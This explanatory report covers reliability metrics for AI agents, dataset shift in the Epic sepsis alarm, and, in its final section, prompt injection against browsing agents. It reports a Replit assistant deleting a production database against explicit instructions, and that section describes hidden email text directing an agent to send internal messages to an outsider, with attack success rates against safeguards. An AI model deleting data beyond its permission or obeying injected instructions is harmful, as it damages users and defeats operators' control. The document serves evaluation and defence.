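Each robustness metric is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score used here is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. It rises with better calibration and better discrimination. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups, using the Brier score for predictability.

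### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over the 26 months that the models span, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks make consistent behaviour easier because they allow fewer ways to proceed.

The study's online dashboard has separate pages for each model, including *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*. Their results on the 26 airline tasks were:

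| Model | Release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled from the oldest of these models to the newest, while outcome consistency rose by 0.07. Claude 3 Haiku scores fairly well on consistency because it fails most tasks on every attempt.

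The consistency scores are based on few runs. All three accuracies are multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs of each task rather than the five the paper describes. With three runs, a task adds 1 to the total if the results agree and 1/9 if they are mixed. On that basis, the published scores correspond to mixed results on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance. Using few runs also tends to inflate an agent's score. The erratic agent from the example would average about 0.76 over three runs instead of its true 0.64, because it has a 73% chance of solving any given task three times in a row.

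Agents repeated the same mix of actions more consistently than they repeated the order of those actions, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task. On the GAIA benchmark, the computing effort for the same task also varied widely between runs.

Nearly all the models performed well when tools broke or data formats changed, but the fault test may have been too mild to show differences between them. The researchers injected faults into 20% of tool calls, but the paper's pseudocode retries each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the real code works the same way, only about a tenth of the faults reached the agent, or roughly 2% of all calls.

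Rewording hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a good deal of accuracy. An agent that misreads an airline request still chooses from a small number of valid tool calls, but one that misreads a research question can start an entirely different web search. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect rewording score in the table is less impressive than it looks, because its accuracy was only 20.5% and had little room to fall.

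Calibration improved clearly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, but most agents remained badly overconfident on the airline tasks. Some of the improvement may just result from higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 95% confidence scores 0.65 on calibration if it succeeds 60% of the time and 0.85 if it succeeds 80% of the time, even though it is no better at predicting when it will fail.

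Discrimination matters more to an operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a human. It generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed level or got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, when Rabanser and colleagues dropped the least confident cases, most models' accuracy was no higher than if cases had been dropped at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. GPT-5.5's 0.72 looks better, but it is based on just 16 failed runs.

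Recent models broke far fewer rules in the airline tasks. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the share of runs in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations, each rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and does something catastrophic in the hundredth therefore scores 0.99. Averaging this score with those of the other groups would hide the problem further, so Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a violation of a hard constraint.

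The separate safety score can hide the same problem. GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96, and its violations have an average severity of 0.6. Severity can only be 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so at least one violation was rated 1, the category GPT-4o was told to use for harms such as data loss and destructive operations. GPT-4o may have misjudged that violation. An operator would still need to read the record of that run before deciding whether to deploy the agent, because the score doesn't show what happened.

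### Faulty tasks and other limits

The original airline test had 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because Cuadron and colleagues had found in 2025 that the other 24 contained errors. *Benchmark*, the dashboard's description of the cleaned test, lists answer keys with the wrong passenger details, answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, ambiguous tasks, and requests for changes on dates that had already passed.

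GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 51.6% on all 50 tasks, according to the dashboard's page on *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, and 67.7% on the 26 tasks without errors. Its calibration score also rose, from 0.68 to 0.81, because an agent that correctly follows the policy and is confident about it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the flawed tasks did not reliably improve consistency across the models, which makes sense because an agent that gives the right answer every time to a task with a wrong key fails every time, and this counts as perfectly consistent.

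Test material can also leak into the agent. Princeton's older accuracy leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, has a December 2025 note about removing an agent whose file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

Even if all 26 tasks are sound, they are a small sample. If an agent solved every one, its failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 12% by the rule of three, and repeating the same 26 tasks would not lower that limit much.

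Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each benchmark, and another could give a different profile. They also note that they used a language model to judge violations, that their choice of metrics was partly subjective, and that a temperature of 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the most accurate settings. They did not test deliberate attacks.

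### Whether better models make this redundant

Reliability is worth measuring separately because two models with the same average accuracy can fail in very different ways when that accuracy is less than perfect. One objection is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. But they reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep building harder tests.

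The formula for outcome consistency shows how quickly the objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency score cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². At 90% accuracy the score can be anything from 0.64 to 1, the full difference between the erratic agent and the steady one. At 99% it must be at least 0.96. Accuracy that high would leave little room for inconsistency, although an agent could still do serious harm in the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

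The study can't show how close the latest models are to that point. In late November 2026, the dashboard, including its *Key Findings*, still had no results for models newer than those in the paper. Some newer models have results on τ²-bench, a successor that adds technical-support tasks in which the customer also operates tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 led the airline tasks with 80.0% on the *τ²-Bench* page of OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. Three weeks earlier, Claude Fable 5 led on that page with 79.9%.

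An older model scores as well as a much newer one, which suggests that the test no longer separates strong models, perhaps because some of its tasks are faulty or ambiguous. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host a model, not the abilities of different models. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether a model fails the same tasks each time.

### When a person checks the work

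Rabanser and colleagues argue that the acceptable error rate should depend on whether a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system. They see this difference as one reason programming assistants became popular despite their mistakes.

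If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, 1% of the final results are wrong, the same as for an unattended agent with a 1% error rate. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, 5% of the final results are wrong, so an operator has to measure how many errors the reviewers catch as well as how many the agent makes.

In 2025, an AI assistant made by Replit, an online programming service, deleted a production database (the live data that a working service depends on) despite instructions forbidding it. People usually expect someone to review a programming assistant's work, but a review afterwards can't prevent a deletion, which takes effect as soon as the command runs. Operators therefore have to set the acceptable error rate for each kind of action, not for the product as a whole. An operator might tolerate a 10% error rate in code that a programmer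 will read, but give the agent no permission to delete live data.

Rabanser and colleagues believe their metrics could have given early warning of the deletion, for example by testing whether the agent still obeyed the ban when the instructions were reworded. That seems too optimistic for a rare failure. Five runs per task would probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 3,000 runs without a deletion. Removing the agent's permission to delete, or requiring a person to approve each deletion, takes less work and doesn't depend on the agent following its instructions.

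Customer service is harder to protect this way, since companies use agents there to avoid having a person check each reply. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer who bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral after the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount later. The airline refused to give him the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

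There is no agreed acceptance level for customer-service agents. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live use, but don't propose any numbers. They contrast this with aviation, which aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A target like that needs an agreed definition of failure and known operating conditions. They think agents currently have neither, because an agent can encounter almost any request, web page or tool.

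### Tests for output that varies

An ordinary software test compares the output with one expected answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that this works poorly for agents because several answers may be acceptable and results vary between runs. The paper recommends methods from software engineering that check more general requirements.

In property-based testing, engineers write down properties that every valid run must satisfy, then generate many different inputs and look for a run that breaks one. For an airline agent, the properties might include these:

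- The refund is never larger than the amount the customer paid.
- The agent confirms the customer's identity before it opens the account.
- No booking changes unless the customer has agreed to the change.

None of these requires the agent to use particular words or take its steps in a fixed order, and none needs an answer key for each task. The last two also catch failures that τ-bench's comparison of databases would miss. If an agent skips the identity check but makes the right change to the real customer's flight, the final database is still correct. Finding the fault requires checking the trajectory, the record of what the agent did at each step. Huo and colleagues report that developers often have tools for viewing these records but rarely turn what they see into automatic tests.

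An agent that refuses every request would pass a test that only checks for overpaid refunds or bookings changed without consent, so the tests also need requests that the agent must fulfil, with a required success rate. By the rule of three, showing that an agent succeeds on at least 95% of runs takes about 60 independent runs without a failure, and more if any of them fail.

Metamorphic testing compares the results of related inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to test a program when nobody can say what the correct output for a single input is. A tester might not know the right answer to a complicated fare question, but can still require that two wordings of the question get the same answer. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adapts this to agents by comparing the final state of the system. If an agent is asked to schedule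 the same meeting in two different wordings, that meeting should end up in the calendar both times, whatever steps the agent took and however it phrased its reply.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 tests of this kind on three language models, based on 36 relations between inputs. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, and the failure rate for one relation reached 80%. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old. Not every failure was a real error, because a paraphrase sometimes changes the meaning by accident and two different answers may both be acceptable. The test also can't detect an agent that gives the same wrong answer to both wordings.

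Fixing a fault is harder than finding it. In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads an engineer to a particular piece of code, but an agent's mistake may come from the model's internal numbers, which the operator usually can't change. A property is still useful then, because the operator can check it while the agent is running. For example, if the software blocks any refund larger than the original payment, the airline won't pay an excessive refund even if the agent proposes one.

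## A hospital sepsis alarm when the patients changed

A system that always gives the same output for the same input can still become unreliable when the cases it handles change. The Epic Sepsis Model is an alarm that hundreds of US hospitals use. The mix of patients it monitored changed in spring 2020, when COVID-19 patients arrived and hospitals cancelled planned operations. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched the alarm off.

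Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever also occur in many other illnesses. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model multiplies facts from a patient's record by fixed weights and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates several times an hour. Each hospital chooses its own decision threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 and that a committee at Michigan chose 6.

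### The validation at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Staff had often already acted on the cases it caught, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

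The study also reported how well the scores ranked sepsis cases above other stays, using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the same measure as discrimination in the agent tests, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to differences in how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities.

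Dating sepsis by the clinician's response makes a model look better than it is, because the response itself leaves traces in the record. The original model counted antibiotics among its inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in 77,582 Michigan stays by counting only the scores from before certain events:

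| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last measure, the model was no better than chance at warning staff about patients they had not already begun to investigate. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that an alarm might strike a reasonable balance if 60% of its alerts were right.

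### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

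The cancelled operations explain only part of this. People who come in for planned surgery are usually healthier than other patients, but even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have caused an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to only 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts must have come from patients who were sicker, or were rated sicker by the model, than those the hospitals had treated before.

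Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh, a co-author, chaired the committee that decided to pause the alerts. The paper's explanation is plausible, but the study of 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy, so it can't show how many of the extra alerts were false.

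The committee arguably didn't need to know. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that hospitals had designed their responses to the alarm around bacterial sepsis. Neither publication mentions a preset number of alerts at which the hospital would act. Michigan later turned the alerts back on and used the original model until it adopted a revised version in November 2024.

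### Three ways the patients can change

Let x stand for a patient's signs and y for whether the patient has sepsis. The mix of patients changes when P(x), the frequency of each combination of signs, changes but P(y|x), the risk for a patient with given signs, stays the same. If a hospital cancels planned surgery, the average patient is sicker, but patients with the same signs still have the same risk. A well-calibrated model stays calibrated in this case, although it raises more alerts. A model that was accurate only for the most common patients may get worse.

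When only P(y), the frequency of sepsis, changes, patients with and without sepsis still show the same signs as before. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but the share of alerts that are right changes. In the 2021 validation, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. If sepsis fell from 7% of stays to 2%, about 4% of alerts would be right, and if it rose to 14%, about 24% would be. Elkan's formula can correct the scores for this kind of change.

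The link between signs and disease changes when patients with the same signs become more or less likely to have the disease. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with a fever have bacterial sepsis. If another 100 patients arrive with fevers caused by a virus, and none of them has bacterial sepsis, the risk for a patient with a fever falls from 10% to 5%. Adjusting the old scores cannot reliably correct for this without new data on outcomes.

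Real events often combine these changes, and many have ordinary causes. Finlayson and colleagues list new laboratory tests, record-software updates that redefine a variable, and payment rules that encourage doctors to record sepsis more often. Wider use of statins, which lower cholesterol, also made older models of heart risk inaccurate. Moving a model between hospitals can have similar effects. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

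Slow drift may be less dramatic than the effects of a pandemic, but small losses accumulate if nobody updates the model. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model for US veterans. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

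### Comparing the inputs

The quickest way to look for drift is to compare recent inputs with older ones, because this doesn't require knowing who had sepsis. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An engineer sorts patients into categories and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of patients in category i during the reference period and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose that the share of patients with a fever rises from 10% to 30%, so the share without one falls from 90% to 70%. Then

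PSI = (0.3 − 0.1) × ln(0.3/0.1) + (0.7 − 0.9) × ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.220 + 0.050 = 0.27

This is just above 0.25, the customary alarm level, which is a convention unrelated to how much harm a change does. The same calculation for the alerts in the 24 hospitals, which rose from 9% to 21% of patients, gives about 0.10. A monitor that tracked alerts this way would not have raised an alarm while nurses were complaining. The PSI also ignores the number of patients, because it uses only shares.

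Comparing inputs works well for faults such as a software update that starts recording temperature in different units. It misses a change in the link between signs and disease if the signs stay equally common. If viral fevers replaced bacterial ones in equal numbers, the PSI for fever would be zero. Checking each sign separately also misses new combinations of signs. A large shift in an input that barely affects the score can set off a needless alarm.

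### Unfamiliar patients and abstention

A monitor can also score how unfamiliar each patient is. One method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a patient is from the average after accounting for how signs usually vary together. For two signs, measured in standard deviations from their averages as z₁ and z₂, with a correlation of r between them, the squared distance is

D² = (z₁² − 2r × z₁ × z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

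Suppose temperature and pulse have a correlation of 0.8. A patient with both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a D² of 2.5. If the temperature is equally high but the pulse is 1.5 standard deviations below average, D² is 22.5, because that combination is rare even though neither reading is unusual alone.

The model may be right about an unfamiliar patient and wrong about one who looks familiar. A person with COVID-19, for example, might have the same temperature, pulse and breathing rate as many earlier patients with bacterial pneumonia. A distance measure based on those signs would not distinguish them, even though the cause of the illness was new.

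The system can abstain and leave the judgement to staff when a patient is too unfamiliar or the score is too uncertain. The revised Epic model does something like this. Epic recommends disregarding its scores in the first hour if the results of a basic blood test are missing, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without that test, so the model gave no usable warning for them.

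Abstention can therefore make an error rate look better by leaving out difficult cases. An operator should report how often the system abstains and how many of the patients it leaves to staff have sepsis. Staff also have to be available to take those cases, which was a problem in spring 2020.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a more formal basis for abstaining. It replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and promises that the set will contain the true one at a chosen rate, known as the coverage. For 90% coverage, the usual procedure is:

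1. Take n past patients with known outcomes whom the model did not train on.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the outcome that actually occurred. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort these scores and find the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be no more than q.

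With 99 past patients, q is the 90th lowest score, say 0.8. If the model gives a new patient a 30% risk of sepsis, "sepsis" scores 0.7 and "no sepsis" scores 0.3, so the set contains both and the system abstains. At a risk of 5%, "sepsis" scores 0.95, which is above q, so the set contains only "no sepsis".

The promise holds because a new patient from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and so has a 90% chance of landing in the lowest 90. This is true even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce more sets that contain both answers.

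But the guarantee holds on average across all patients, not within each group. If 7% of patients have sepsis, a system that always answered "no sepsis" would have 93% coverage and miss every case. Calculating a separate q from past sepsis patients solves this problem by guaranteeing coverage among patients who have sepsis.

The coverage guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift because new patients come from a different population than the old ones. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true outcome for 94% of patients without a fever and 54% of those with one. If 10% of patients have a fever, overall coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%. If 30% do, it falls to 82%, even though coverage within each group is unchanged. Giving more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones can restore the guarantee if the weights are correct and only the mix of patients has changed. If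 the relationship between fever and the outcome has also changed, past outcomes are no longer reliable evidence about new patients, and coverage among those with a fever can fall below 54%.

### Waiting for outcomes, and changing them

To detect a change in the link between signs and disease, a hospital eventually has to compare the model's scores with what happened to patients. These outcomes are few and arrive late. Michigan had about eight sepsis cases a day in the 2021 study, or about 56 a week. With a week's cases, the 95% interval around a sensitivity of 33% would extend roughly 12 percentage points either way, so even a fall to 25% could easily look like chance. Detection also depends on the measure, since doubling every score would leave the AUC unchanged but could greatly increase the number of alerts. *From model failure to system harm* warns that hospitals can miss changes in workload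 and delays if they monitor only measures like the AUC.

An alarm that helps doctors prevent sepsis can also appear less accurate, because the prevented cases are counted as false alerts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without extra treatment. The alarm flags 200 patients, including 60 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 60% and 30% of its alerts are correct. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 cases. The hospital then records 70 cases of sepsis, 30 of them flagged, so the alarm's sensitivity appears to be 43% and 15% of its alerts appear to be correct.

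Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65%. A hospital that trusted such figures might retrain or abandon a useful model.

They propose a correction that uses the alarm's effect on the overall frequency of the outcome:

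true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in outcome frequency / share of patients flagged)

In the example, treatment lowers the frequency of sepsis from 10% to 7%, a change of −0.03, and the alarm flags 20% of patients. The corrected figure is 0.15 + 0.03/0.2 = 0.30, which is right. But the −0.03 is hard to know, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the alerts. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment, which requires accounting for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and no test can confirm that they have done so. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give a more direct answer, but could deprive those patients of care.

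Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Some definitions count a patient as septic only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient who didn't need them, the false alarm can be recorded as a correct one.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Currey and Tarabichi published a test of it in an emergency department in 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) published the first large study across several health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency visits, and set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

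| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The original model, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. The revised model did better in all four systems. It also kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The original had done badly on that test.

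The table still makes the model look somewhat better than it is. If the Michigan cases without a usable score count as misses, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. The table also counts an alert as correct if sepsis developed at any later point in the visit. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. The revised model's alerts were also already live, so they may have influenced the orders that defined sepsis in the study. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded frequency of sepsis did not change and the old model had been prompting staff in the same way.

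In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the revised model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff its scores. Over 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition Epic had trained it on, the model caught 82% of cases at a threshold of 9, and 11% of its alerts were correct. They found no drift, but the test lasted less than six months.

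Comparing these AUCs with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the patients were different. In the Mass General Brigham study, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among people admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Comparing both versions on the same patients gives better evidence.

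Epic advises customers to validate and customise its models locally, a spokesperson said in a statement reported by the journalist Anuja Vaidya. The differences between hospitals in the table support that advice. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the revised model and more than 100 were still using the original.

### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers a device's whole life, including maintenance and performance monitoring after sale. The recommendations are not binding. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, although the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the coming year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical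 robots next year*.

The rules on planned updates are more developed. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. Changes to an approved device usually need a new submission, but a change that follows an authorised plan does not, if the device remains safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to identify likely updates early, attach testing and monitoring procedures to each, and carry them out exactly as planned.

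Such a plan suits slow drift, because a manufacturer can foresee that a model will need retraining on recent patients. It would have been less useful in April 2020, when Michigan needed to stop the alerts within weeks and nobody had data for a replacement. So hospitals also need someone with the authority to switch a model off and an easy way for nurses and doctors to report problems.

The FDA has not said how much drift is acceptable. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. The study of the veterans' model recommends regular audits and suggests that regulators could set limits on drift. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to monitor medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images instead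 of a single risk score.

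## Web-browsing agents and instructions hidden by attackers

An agent that browses the web or sorts email has to read text from strangers. Some of that text may be a prompt injection, an instruction planted so that the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. Attackers can therefore cause errors deliberately, whereas the patients who set off needless sepsis alerts in 2020 were not trying to fool the alarm.

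Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report the company published with Claude Opus 5, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an email. Hidden text in the email instructs the agent to send recent internal messages to an outsider. The same text could work on any agent that reads it, so an attacker can also put it on a public page without choosing a particular victim.

### Why an agent can obey the wrong person

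A language model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the contents of every page or email a tool returns. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to treat the parts differently. But the model still computes its next step from the whole sequence, so a sentence on a web page can influence what it does much as a sentence from the user can.

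Databases had a similar weakness when programs pasted customers' text into commands. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. That fix is hard to copy for agents, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A user may ask it to follow the installation steps on a page, or to do whatever a colleague requests by email. The agent can't ignore every instruction in outside text, so it has to judge which ones serve the user's request, and it sometimes judges wrongly.

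Developers train models to resist these attacks and add safeguards around them. Anthropic uses probes, which are small detectors that monitor a model's internal activity and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, an auto mode setting combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. An attack then has to get past one check on the text the model reads and another on the actions it tries to take. If each check missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. Their mistakes may well be related, though, since an attack that makes a harmful action look like part of the user's task could get past both.

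### One attempt and a hundred attempts

In November 2025 the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). The benchmark drew on a contest among thousands of red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts produced at least one success 33.6% of the time, and 100 attempts did so 63% of the time.

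If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured figure is slightly lower at ten attempts and much lower at 100.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If 37% of scenarios resist every attack and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, a single attempt succeeds 0.63 × 7.5% = 4.7% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeds in 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) = 34% of scenarios. At least one of 100 attempts succeeds in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, or 63% of the total. These rates almost exactly match the measured ones.

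This doesn't prove that 37% of scenarios are safe, because other mixtures would fit as well, including some in which the hardest scenarios are broken after a thousand attempts. But any variation between scenarios makes the result lower than the independent formula predicts, because many of the later attempts go to scenarios that have already been broken or are very hard to break. The same clustering affected pass^k for the customer-service agents.

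In one test of Opus 5, the agent operated a computer through its screen while an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in the same scenario. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have fallen in about nine scenarios. An operator who saw only the 0.54% would underestimate the risk in the scenario where about one attempt in 13 worked and overestimate it in the rest.

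### Anthropic's figures from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

The table below collects figures from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026), except the Opus 4.5 browser figures, which come from Anthropic's page on its defences. In each result, the first number is the share of attempts that succeeded and the second is the share of scenarios with at least one success. Shade is Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice.

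| Setting | Model | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | Shade | 200 | 0.3% / 10% | 0.1% / 7.5% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | Shade | 200 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | Shade, retrained | 200 | 7.03% / 57.5% | 2.09% / 37.5% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | Shade, retrained | 200 | 0.56% / 32.5% | 0.18% / 10% |
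| Computer use | Opus 4.5 | Shade | 200 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | Shade, stronger version | 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | 9.7% / 57.1% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | Shade, as used for Opus 4.7 | 200 | 7.14% / 50% | 5.11% / 57.1% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | Shade, as used for Opus 4.8 | 200 | 0.54% / 7.1% | 0.25% / 7.1% |
| Browser | Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker | 100 | 8.0% / not given | 1.4% / not given |
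| Browser | Opus 4.6 | Adaptive attacker, 389 scenarios | 10 | 0.29% / 2.1% | 0.08% / 0.8% |
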